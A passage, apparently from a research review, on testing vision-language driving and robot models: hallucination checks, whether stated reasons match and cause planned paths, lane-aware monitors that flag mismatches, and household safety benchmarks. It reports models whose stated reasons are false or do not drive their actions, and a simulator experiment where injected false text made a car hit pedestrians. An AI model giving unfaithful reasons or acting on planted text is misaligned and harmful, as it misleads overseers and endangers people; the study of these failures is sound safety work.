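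The check can also create an omission by removing a true sentence, such as "There are people", from a correct description. It can't add a road user that no description mentioned, and omissions were already the bigger problem.

Using several different models should help, because they are less likely to share a mistake. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, collected descriptions of each scene from three small VLMs. They turned every description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stacked the lists into a table M. They then split the table into two parts,

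M = R + E

where R contains the patterns that the descriptions share and E contains what is left over. The description with the smallest leftover is closest to the consensus, and the method selects that one.

The method selected descriptions that contained no hallucination 87% of the time, compared with 71 to 80% for the three models on their own. When the models debated and revised their descriptions, 79 to 82% contained no hallucination, and the process took two to three times as long. The method needed 0.84 seconds per scene, which is fast enough for advice about roadworks ahead but not for emergency braking. Long and colleagues deliberately used small images and settings that provoke errors, so the gain may differ under other conditions.

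Long and colleagues' score counts only invented details, and choosing the consensus favours descriptions that say little. In their example, the chosen description mentions several parked cars, a person near the kerb and light traffic. Other descriptions of the same street included a bus and a traffic light, but the example doesn't show whether those were real. If only one of the three models notices an officer in the road, the method will tend to discard that model's description. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the method also fails when every model makes the same mistake.

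A system could instead act only on confident answers. Mammen and colleagues tested whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using a score that accounts for how much the answer depends on the image. On the driving theory questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 49% to 57% of the time, depending on the model and the damage to the image. Chance would give 50%. On the questions about objects, the highest figure was 67%, with clean images. A threshold on this score would block right answers almost as readily as wrong ones.

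Mammen and colleagues also tried Visual Evidence Augmentation, which uses the model's attention to emphasise the relevant parts of the image before it answers. With clean images, Alpamayo 1.5 gained seven to eight percentage points on two of the four datasets, and it kept most of that gain with damaged images. It lost four points on a dataset about distances and movement. They attribute the loss to the method adding no information about motion, but Qwen3.5-9B gained six points on the same dataset, so that can't be the whole explanation. The other three models mostly gained little or got worse. A carmaker could use the method for a model and task on which it has measured a benefit, but not as a general remedy.

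Telling the model what is wrong with its input may help. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the damage in the question, for instance that a camera had failed, several models began to reply that they couldn't determine the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images fell by 13 points. The test had no option to abstain, so such replies lowered the score, but in a car they may be an improvement. Without the hint, the models rarely mentioned the damage, although many could identify it when asked directly. A car already monitors its cameras, so it could add the hint to the prompt automatically.

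Training produced the largest gains in these studies, as with the two models in DriveAnswer, and was the only one of these methods that taught a model to locate the evidence it had been missing. It requires access to the model's weights and thousands of examples from the roads where the car will drive. A separate check can also catch road users the VLM misses, by comparing its answer with the objects that lidar, radar or a conventional detector has found. If the detector finds a person in the lane and the VLM's description doesn't include one, the car can slow down without working out which is right. The comparison doesn't help when both detect the person and only the meaning of a raised hand is in doubt.

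## Whether the model's stated reasons count as evidence

A driving VLA that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" before it brakes seems to offer two things that other networks can't. After a crash, investigators could read why the car acted as it did. During a drive, a checker could compare the planned path with the sentence and block a path that speeds up instead. The text might also expose errors that a geometric checker misses. If the model writes "proceed because the light is green" while an officer is holding up a palm, a reader can see that the model overlooked the officer.

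A model's stated reason deserves trust only if it has three properties. Say the model reports that the car is slowing for a pedestrian in its way. The reason has to be true of the scene, so there must be a pedestrian in the way. The planned path has to match the reason, so the car must slow down. The reason also has to influence the path, so the model would have planned something else if the text had been different. Researchers call a reason faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action, and influence is the part of faithfulness that they can test from outside the model. A car might slow down because the van ahead is braking, while the stated reason is a real pedestrian on the kerb. The path then matches the text, but the text gives the wrong cause.

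When camera noise changed Alpamayo R1's stated reason, its path also moved much further than usual. This doesn't show that the reason influenced the path, because both depend on the same damaged image.

### How often the reasons are true

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, each pairing a reason with a path. They ran the model in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator, on scenes reconstructed from real drives. Annotators judged each reason from the camera images without looking at the path. They accepted it only if the images supported it, the proposed manoeuvre was safe and the argument made sense.

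Fifty of the reasons, a third of the total, failed. Of these, 43 included a claim that the images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was actually in the next lane. Seven proposed something unsafe, such as nudging left towards an oncoming car, and six were incoherent. Some failed in two ways.

Annotators accepted most of the model's reasons for routine driving (61 of 75 for keeping in lane and 40 of 52 for following a vehicle), but fewer than half for changing lanes (16 of 42) and yielding (3 of 8). This makes the reasons less useful to investigators, who are more likely to need an explanation for a lane change than for staying in lane.

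An object can also be present without affecting the car. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which objects in real street scenes affected the car, which could soon affect it and which were irrelevant. The best model, Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which builds on the same language model, scored 36.9%. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted unreadable replies as wrong, and answering quiz questions isn't the task NVIDIA trained Alpamayo for. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with path accuracy. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but testing how well a model explains a scene is clearly no substitute for testing how it drives.

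### Checking the path against the reason

In 26 of the 100 pairs with acceptable reasons, the path didn't match the action stated in the text. Seven of those 26 paths (27%) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching paths (3%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 14% to 46% for the mismatched paths and about 1% to 9% for the matching ones. A mismatch was therefore a warning sign in this sample, though its strength is uncertain.

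Mismatches between the text and the path are hard to detect automatically because the text refers to lanes, while the path is a list of positions relative to the car. In one scene, Alpamayo's text described a nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the road curved to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which could be mistaken for a contradiction.

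Yu and colleagues' lane-aware monitor corrects for this. It takes possible routes from a detailed map, finds the one the path follows most closely, and measures the path's distance from the centre of that lane at each moment. A second model, the judge, uses these distances, the path and the stated reason to score how well the reason matches the path, from 1 to 5. The monitor raises an alarm at 1 or 2.

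Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of mismatches that the monitor catches. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table compares four judges. The last three columns refer to the lane-aware monitor.

| Judge | F1 without lane data | F1 with lane data | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Typical time per check |
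|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 23 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 21 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 21 | 18 | not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 23 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Lane data helped every judge, mainly by preventing false alarms on bends. With each judge, the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths. A simple alarm that ignores the text and goes off when another road user is within two seconds' reach of the car caught four, and it also flagged 33 safe paths. The text therefore added useful information, although a stronger conventional monitor might have done better.

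False alarms are a serious problem for a car that makes ten plans a second. Even a perfect mismatch detector would have flagged 19 of the 91 safe paths, because most mismatches were harmless. With the Qwen judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60. Jev, which picks from a list of answers instead of writing text, was the only judge measured that could nearly keep up with the car's planning, and it raised the most false alarms.

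The monitor also depends on someone removing the bad reasons first. The 150 pairs contained 17 unsafe paths, but the test excluded eight of these because annotators had rejected the reasons given for them. People did that filtering by hand, and a car would need software to do it. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, all with acceptable reasons, five paths matched their reasons, so even a perfect mismatch detector would have passed those five.

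Yu and colleagues chose their pairs for variety, so the figures of 33% and 26% aren't rates for ordinary driving. One annotator labelled most of the pairs. A second labelled ten and agreed almost completely with the first, but the two agreed on only 13 of 19 reasons in the hazardous scenes.

### When a robot's plan is right and its arm is wrong

Robots can have the same mismatch. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the robot model π0 to write a plan before moving. On familiar tasks in simulation, its plans were always correct, and most failures came from the arm, which might reach for the cream cheese when the plan was to pick up the soup.

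To address this, the researchers generated ten possible movement sequences for each step and simulated each result. GPT-4o then compared the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot carried out the first sequence that passed. Success on familiar tasks reached 94 to 97%. When they changed the background and camera angle, it fell to 45%, still 17 percentage points above the next best method.

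The predictions came from copies of the same simulator that ran the test, so they were far more accurate than they would be on a real robot. The method also assumes the plan is correct, so if the plan names the wrong bottle, the check makes the robot more likely to pick it up.

### Editing the reason while the images stay the same

To test whether a model's stated reason influences its path, researchers have to change only the reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving VLAs. Each model wrote a reason, the researchers edited it, and the model then produced a path from the edited text and the original images.

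Even harmless rewording can shift a path slightly, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scene s and edit T, the effect is

Δ_T(s) = D(a_T, a_self) − D(a_P, a_self)

where a_self is the path from the model's own text, a_T the path after the edit, a_P the path after a paraphrase, and D the average distance between two paths. If Δ is near zero, changing the meaning had no more effect than rewording it. The table gives the average effects in metres. Its last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

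| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced by filler | Decision taken from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
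| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION, both research models, more than changing its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text made almost no difference, but changing the decision moved the path by about half a metre on average and the endpoint by 1.6 to 2.1 metres.

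Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the largest of these effects was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, because blanking the cameras removes the model's whole view of the road, while editing a sentence changes one decision. A car that perfectly followed a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move only a metre or two. Comparing each shift with the one described in the new text would be fairer. The averages also ignore direction, so a path that moved the wrong way would count as a response.

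The researchers then reversed the experiment by erasing the object named in the reason from the images, along with its shadow and reflections. The three models they tested this way no longer mentioned the object, so this part of the text depended on the images. But the path didn't always change to match the new text. After one removal, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its reason from nudging right to nudging left but kept nearly the same path. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

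With unedited images and text, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side it had announced in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM. The Alpamayo figures probably understate how often the models' paths matched their announcements. The researchers judged direction by the path's sideways position at its end and describe no correction for the shape of the road, so they could have counted the correct nudge around the rubbish bin as a contradiction. A car that nudges around a parked van may also be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended seven metres apart, which suggests they were proper turns, for which the endpoint is a reasonable test.

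### Why two studies describe the same model differently

In VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues at Uber also replaced the models' text, but in the CARLA simulator, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text in the same way, and the planned path didn't change.

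In closed-loop driving, these small effects added up because the car kept replanning with the false text. After 5.9 seconds, a car whose text falsely described a vehicle ahead had travelled 20 metres less than normal. The experiment also helps explain why Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck on the empty suburban road. When the researchers replaced its text about imaginary obstacles with an instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time.

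ORION's text agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, but the meaning of the text had little effect on those actions. One of ORION's own texts shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres, and the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres. Text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, and an instruction to accelerate made the car brake. ORION's text and actions apparently agreed because both followed from the same images. Ranking the two models by agreement alone would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

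The two studies therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In both, the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5 and hardly affects ORION, and Alpamayo R1 falls behind its successor. They disagree about how strongly the text affects Alpamayo 1.5, largely because one compares the effect with that of blinding the car and the other with driving on an empty road. The images also matter, because Alpamayo probably gets less information from CARLA's unfamiliar graphics and relies more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper bounds.

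*CausalDriveBench* includes a result that fits neither study. Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons, and its path stayed the same. The path also didn't change when they masked the images, so strong visual evidence can't explain the result. But this result comes from a single scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues used 349 recorded driving events.

### A faithful reason can cause a crash

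A model's stated reason is useful as an explanation only if it influences what the car does, but that influence also means a false reason can change how the car drives. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles on a simulated road and repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 false text saying that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car had always stopped when the model used its own text, but with the false text it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane.

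In those trials, researchers wrote the text and repeated it at every step, in a simulator where text probably affects the path more than usual. A model's own mistakes would be less persistent. Even so, the reasons Alpamayo 1.5 gives affect its path and are often wrong, at least in the varied scenes of *Drive the Thoughts*. A safety case for such a model has to treat its text as a possible cause of harm. With a model like ORION, a false sentence does less damage, but the text can't be used to explain why the car acted as it did.

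### Training the reasons and the path to agree

Developers can reward a model during training when its text and path agree. This can teach the model to base its path on the text, or to write text that describes the path it would have chosen anyway. The outputs may look identical, and the only way to tell the difference is to edit the text and see whether the path changes.

Alpamayo 1.5 offers some evidence that training a model to act consistently with its stated reasoning can increase that reasoning's influence on its path. Its training included reinforcement learning aimed at this consistency, and negating its stated decision moved the path by 0.60 metres, compared with 0.10 metres for Alpamayo R1. Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in this later training, but Nguyen and colleagues say Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger base model and more training data, so the reward may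 not explain the whole difference.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first looked at 200 examples from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check five links in a driving model's output:

- from the scene to its description
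- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the decision
- from the decision to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

A separate planner was trained with both the critic's scores and path accuracy as rewards. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of its outputs passed all five checks, up from 27.7% before this training. Rewarding path accuracy alone gave 43.4%, and rewarding similarity to expert reasoning gave 57.5%. The average path error was 4.32 metres with the combined reward and 4.17 metres with the accuracy reward alone.

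Google's Gemini supplied the labels that trained the critic and also graded the final outputs, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95% of the links in a sample, which limits how much of the gain those preferences could explain. The critic improved the links to the path most, but the reward for expert-like reasoning did better at grounding the description in the scene, which is where most of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons failed in *Drive the Thoughts*.

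To test rare events, Foutter and colleagues added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. The Pinocchio-trained planner gave a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the planners succeeded in only about five and three scenes, respectively. They also acknowledge that passing every check is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a planner could write consistent text and still compute its path without using it.

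In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to address this problem in the training data. They ran rule-based planners in simulation and recorded which safety rules applied, which manoeuvres the planner considered and which it chose. They turned these records into text and trained a VLM with 4 billion parameters to write such text and then a path. Compared with training on paths alone, this method with three cameras reduced the average path error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres and the share of paths with large errors from 8.3% to 6.4%.

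The recorded reasons determined the rule-based planners' paths, so Gao and colleagues' claim that reasoning is tied to motion "by construction" is true of the planners, but not of the student model trained on their output. The student learns to reproduce both the text and the path, and it can still work out the path from the images without relying on the text. Its lower error shows that training on the reasons is useful, but not that the student follows them. The tests were also open-loop comparisons with the planners' paths.

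Neither project reports editing the trained planner's text and measuring whether its path changes to match. This test would be simple to run on the same scenes before and after training. If the text and path agreed more after training, but the path responded no more to edits, the training would have made the model better at describing its driving without increasing the descriptions' effect on the driving.

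## Testing robot planners for failed tasks and unsafe plans

A household robot asked to warm a cup of soup in the microwave may close its gripper beside the cup and lift nothing. It may bring the sugar bowl because its model mistook the bowl for the cup. Or it may put the right cup in the microwave without spilling and start it, even though the cup is steel and could cause sparks.

Each failure needs a different test. Testers can find the missed grasp by running the task many times and counting successes. That count also includes the runs with the sugar bowl but doesn't show their cause, so testers also put similar objects side by side, or ask for a different object in the same scene, and check whether the robot changes its choice. The robot passes both tests with the steel cup because it puts the right object in the right place. To catch that mistake, testers have to compare the robot's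 plan or movement with safety rules.

When a VLM plans and a VLA moves the arm, testers can find the source of a failure by replacing one of them. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes testing Google's robot-planning VLM with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person steering the robot remotely. If a skilled operator follows the planner's instructions and still delivers the wrong object, the planner is probably at fault.

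### How testers decide that a run succeeded

Simulation software tracks where every object is, so testers can define success as a condition, such as "the cup is in the microwave and the door is closed". A run succeeds if the condition becomes true before a time limit. With a real robot, a person usually has to judge the result and put everything back for the next run. This takes minutes per run, so tests on real robots tend to have few runs.

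The time limit and the exact success condition can greatly change a model's score. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, ran a published robot model on a simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. The model succeeded in 58% of runs, compared with the published 87.4%. Gupta attributes the gap to allowing 300 steps instead of 1,000 and requiring the block to cover more of the target.

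### What small changes do to high scores

LIBERO is a widely used simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. Its four sets of ten tasks vary object positions, the objects themselves, goals and task length. Developers normally train a model on demonstrations of these tasks before testing it on them. Scores are now so high that they barely separate the models. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models for *SafeVLA-Bench*, and 15 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

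*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks but changed one feature of the scene at a time. The benchmark has 10,030 variants (*DIVA*, 2026). Under the official rules, a model trains only on the original demonstrations and attempts each variant once. On the unchanged tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 76.5% of runs, π0 in 94.2% and OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, in 97.1%. The table gives their success rates (%) after each change, along with those of MCF-Proto, a model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

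| What changed | Variants | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 1,599 | 1.1 | 15.8 | 59.7 | 69.7 |
| Arm's starting pose | 1,550 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 37.2 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 4.4 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Background | 1,076 | 25.3 | 78.5 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 19.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 84.0 |
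| Layout of objects | 1,525 | 31.6 | 70.4 | 77.1 | 82.1 |

Newer models do better, but unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts both how the scene will change and how to move. The model scored 96.2% when the arm started in a different pose, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. Its reported overall score is 87.8%, 2.1 points above π0.5. That doesn't match the scores for the separate changes, which could average at most about 83% with the mix of variants in the table, even if the model had never failed on noisy images.

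An overall score can also hide severe failure under one condition. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a model that ranked fourth of 14 overall but succeeded only 9.8% of the time after the camera moved. Its developer could still use it with a fixed camera if the ODD required one and the robot checked the camera's position before starting. For a home robot whose owner might knock the camera, the score after camera movement matters more than the overall ranking.

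Fei and colleagues also investigated why some changes affected performance so little. Several models still performed well under new lighting, largely because the robot had a second camera on its wrist, close to the object. Blacking out every camera reduced success to almost zero, but three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs when only the outside camera was blacked out. Adding distracting objects had little effect on several models, but moving the target object greatly reduced their success, which suggests that they had partly memorised where to reach.

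Rewording the instruction also seemed fairly harmless but, worryingly, this may be because the model was ignoring it. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one set of tasks with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup anyway. π0.5 can be too sensitive to wording. In tests by Watts and Cui, changing "stove" to "hot plate" was enough to stop it.

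A robot that does not follow its instructions can create hazards as well as fail the task. *OGAM* (2026) tested OpenVLA on 87 new instructions made by recombining familiar words. A language model classed 24 of them as feasible, and OpenVLA completed none of those. In 43 runs, it carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead. Thirteen runs created hazards that the instructions had not asked for. For example, when told to "put the rack in the stove", the robot switched the stove on and left it. A success count would not distinguish that run from one in which the arm never moved.

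### Successful runs that break safety rules

Fan and colleagues checked recorded simulator runs against eight safety rules. For example, the rules limit contact force to 200 newtons and forbid pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres or tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. The software applies only the rules that suit the task, so it ignores tilt when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

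The 15 models with success rates above 90% on LIBERO broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of its runs, but in 21.4% of all its runs it succeeded while breaking a rule. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as π0.5 (81.9% against 42.3%), yet each model followed the rules in only about half of its runs.

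"Unsafe" here includes violations as minor as nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres. On one drawer task, every successful run by every model broke a rule, so the task or the limit may be the problem. More seriously, in 7.1% of LIBERO runs, the robot succeeded but either hit itself or far exceeded a limit, which for contact force means 400 newtons or more. The simulator's force readings are approximate, and its scenes contain no people.

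*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) suggests more hopefully that skilled models can also be safer. Of the four models it compared, the strongest, OpenVLA-OFT, was unsafe in 12.5% of its successful runs, and the weakest in 37.5%. In one group of five models tested in the RoboCasa kitchens, the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45% and 48% even as the success rate nearly doubled. The two benchmarks use different tasks and rules. Plausibly, greater skill prevents clumsy accidents but doesn't correct habits that training never penalised.

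Training can discourage unsafe ways of completing a task. Fan and colleagues collected 607 pairs of successful π0.5 runs, one safe and one unsafe from the same starting position, and trained the model to prefer the safe one. On one set of LIBERO tasks, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

None of the eight rules would catch the steel cup in the microwave, because they concern force, movement and tilt. Catching it requires knowing what metal does in a microwave.

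### Google DeepMind's tests of physical danger

Google DeepMind calls this kind of knowledge semantic safety and tests it with a family of benchmarks named ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version and tested whether written rules could improve a model's answers. Automatically amending one generated set of rules raised agreement with the benchmark's answers from 68.7% to 80.6%. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scored DeepMind's early robot models by how often their judgments of safe or unsafe matched people's.

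Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe the harder ASIMOV-2.0. It starts from reports of real injuries treated in about 100 US emergency departments. Gemini turned these into short scenarios, such as a three-year-old with a grandparent's pill in his mouth, and proposed an action for each. Five people answered the safety questions about every scenario, and the researchers dropped scenarios on which they disagreed too much. The benchmark has three parts:

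- 319 written scenarios, with questions about the likely injury, its severity and the effect of the proposed action
- 287 videos made with Google's Veo 3, with questions that include the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury
- 164 pairs of an image and a physical limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, in which the model has to point to objects the robot may handle

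The strongest models of September 2025 were good at naming dangers in text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging how proposed actions would affect the risk. The top score was 74%, and always answering "no change" would have scored 38%. Only 41 of the 319 actions increased the risk, so even the top score is weak evidence of how reliably a model would spot a harmful action.

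GPT-5 scored 40 percentage points lower at recognising risks in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last useful moment to intervene within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos, but an answer half a second late can still make an intervention useless.

When the models had to point to permitted objects, they pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. This violation rate counts only forbidden choices, so a model that pointed to nothing would have a perfect score. The rate therefore has to be read alongside a measure of correct choices. Jindal and colleagues measured both after training a Gemini robot model on 200 further examples. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy.

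These scores are more than a year old. Google released its current robot-planning VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. Hansen and Xu report that it beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. In their tests, it stopped a humanoid when a person came close and resumed once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planner's actions as well as its knowledge. For example, the planner should refuse unsafe calls to other software, recognise when a task is impossible and ask a person for help when uncertain.

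In its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical applications, including healthcare and transport. Google's safety approach, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, combines the model's judgement with separate low-level systems such as collision avoidance.

### From recognising a hazard to avoiding it

A planner that can identify metal in a microwave as a hazard may still put it there when its task is to heat soup. Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, tested for this by using the same models in two roles. They added hazards to simulated kitchens, such as a phone in the sink. One copy of a model looked at the scene and reported any hazard. Another copy had a household task and was supposed to deal with the hazard before continuing.

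When given both the image and a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the hazards but dealt with only 60.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised 60.8% and dealt with 12.3%. With the image alone, Gemini's figures fell to 52.5% and 33.1%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in seeing the hazards. The researchers ran Gemini on only 100 examples. Their scoring also required the planner to take the corrective action immediately, so a planner that meant to move the phone two steps later would have failed.

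A model can also deal with a hazard it did not recognise. From images alone, Gemini recognised half of the food-spoilage hazards but dealt with all of them, perhaps because closing a fridge is a normal part of a kitchen task.

The most demanding recent test for household agents is *CAPSafe*, by Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) at Toshiba. Its 243 tasks take about 22 steps each, in homes with an average of 96 objects and 12 possible hazards. To microwave a slice of potato, for instance, the planner may have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, avoid a metal plate, reject an expired potato and close the fridge afterwards. The simulator works entirely in text and gives the planner a complete description of the scene, so failures cannot come from misread images.

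The answers come from rules the researchers wrote for 41 causes of harm, not from people labelling each example. Two language models rated how severe each hazard was. Three of the researchers' colleagues then compared 30 pairs of hazards, and their majority verdict matched the models' ranking for 93% of the pairs.

Gemini 3 Pro flagged 99.2% of unsafe actions when it classified them one at a time, but it also rejected almost a quarter of the safe ones. When it planned whole tasks, it completed 78.2% of them safely, the best result of the nine models. The other eight each completed less than 65% safely, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had flagged 96.4% of unsafe actions.

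Farag and colleagues conclude that planning safely is much harder than recognising danger. Part of the gap is simple multiplication, however. If a planner handles each hazard correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of handling all 12 is p¹². For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this gives

0.964¹² ≈ 0.64

which is about as high as any model other than Gemini scored. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same sum gives 91%, well above the 78% it achieved, so multiplication can't explain everything. The calculation is rough, because the number of hazards varies and a plan can also fail without being unsafe. It still shows why a recognition score in the high nineties isn't enough for a long task.

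A weak robot may also look safe because it can't carry out the dangerous action. *HazardArena* (2026) addresses this by pairing safe and unsafe scenarios that need the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a hob. If the robot fails at both, the test doesn't measure its judgement. If it completes the tray task and then heads for the hob, it can make the movements but lacks caution.

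A good score on hazards described to the model is therefore weak evidence that a physical robot will act safely. The robot also has to notice the hazard through its cameras, remember it while planning and move as planned, and none of these benchmarks tests all of those stages for the same hazard on real hardware. Someone may also deliberately manipulate a robot's model. Li and colleagues survey this threat, which scores on ordinary household tasks don't measure.

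### Testing a robot inside a learned world model

Building a detailed simulator for every kitchen is slow, and real trials are slower. A third way to test is with a learned world model, a network that is usually trained on video and predicts what the cameras would see next if the robot made a given movement. The VLA starts from a real image of the kitchen and chooses a short run of movements. The world model generates the resulting images, and the VLA responds to them as if they were real. At the end, a person or a VLM watches the generated video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

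To check whether such results can be trusted, testers run several robot models from matching starting scenes, both in the world model and on a real robot, and compare the success rates. Suppose three models succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real runs, and in 60%, 75% and 90% of generated runs. The ranking is right and the correlation is perfect, so the world model would be useful for choosing between them. But the generated runs give the best model a 10% failure rate when the real rate is 20%, which would be a serious error in a safety case.

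Real and generated runs can also have the same number of failures without failing in the same cases. Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 100 real runs and in 20 of the 100 matching generated runs. If the failures were unrelated, only about four of the pairs would fail in both versions. A developer who wants to learn which cups the robot drops therefore has to compare each real run with its generated match.

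Generated and real results are most likely to differ when the images don't contain enough information to determine what happens. A picture of a cup doesn't show how heavy or slippery it is, so the world model may generate a firm grip on a cup that would slip in reality. Small errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the last one. And a model trained mostly on successful demonstrations has few examples of spills and collisions to learn from. Jindal and colleagues had to discard Veo 3 videos that broke the laws of physics, even though they needed only five- to ten-second clips. Fan and colleagues warn that even a conventional physics simulator smooths out brief, hard impacts, and generated video contains no force measurements.

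The VLM that judges whether a robot completed its task can also be wrong. Gemini Robotics ER 2 placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time, which Hansen and Xu report was better than competing models. Deciding whether a finished task succeeded may be easier, but a VLM's verdicts need checking against people's before anyone relies on them to count successes.

### How much a small real trial can establish

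Real trials avoid these problems but rarely include enough runs. Suppose the robot warms the soup correctly 20 times out of 20. If its true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − q)²⁰. The highest failure rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

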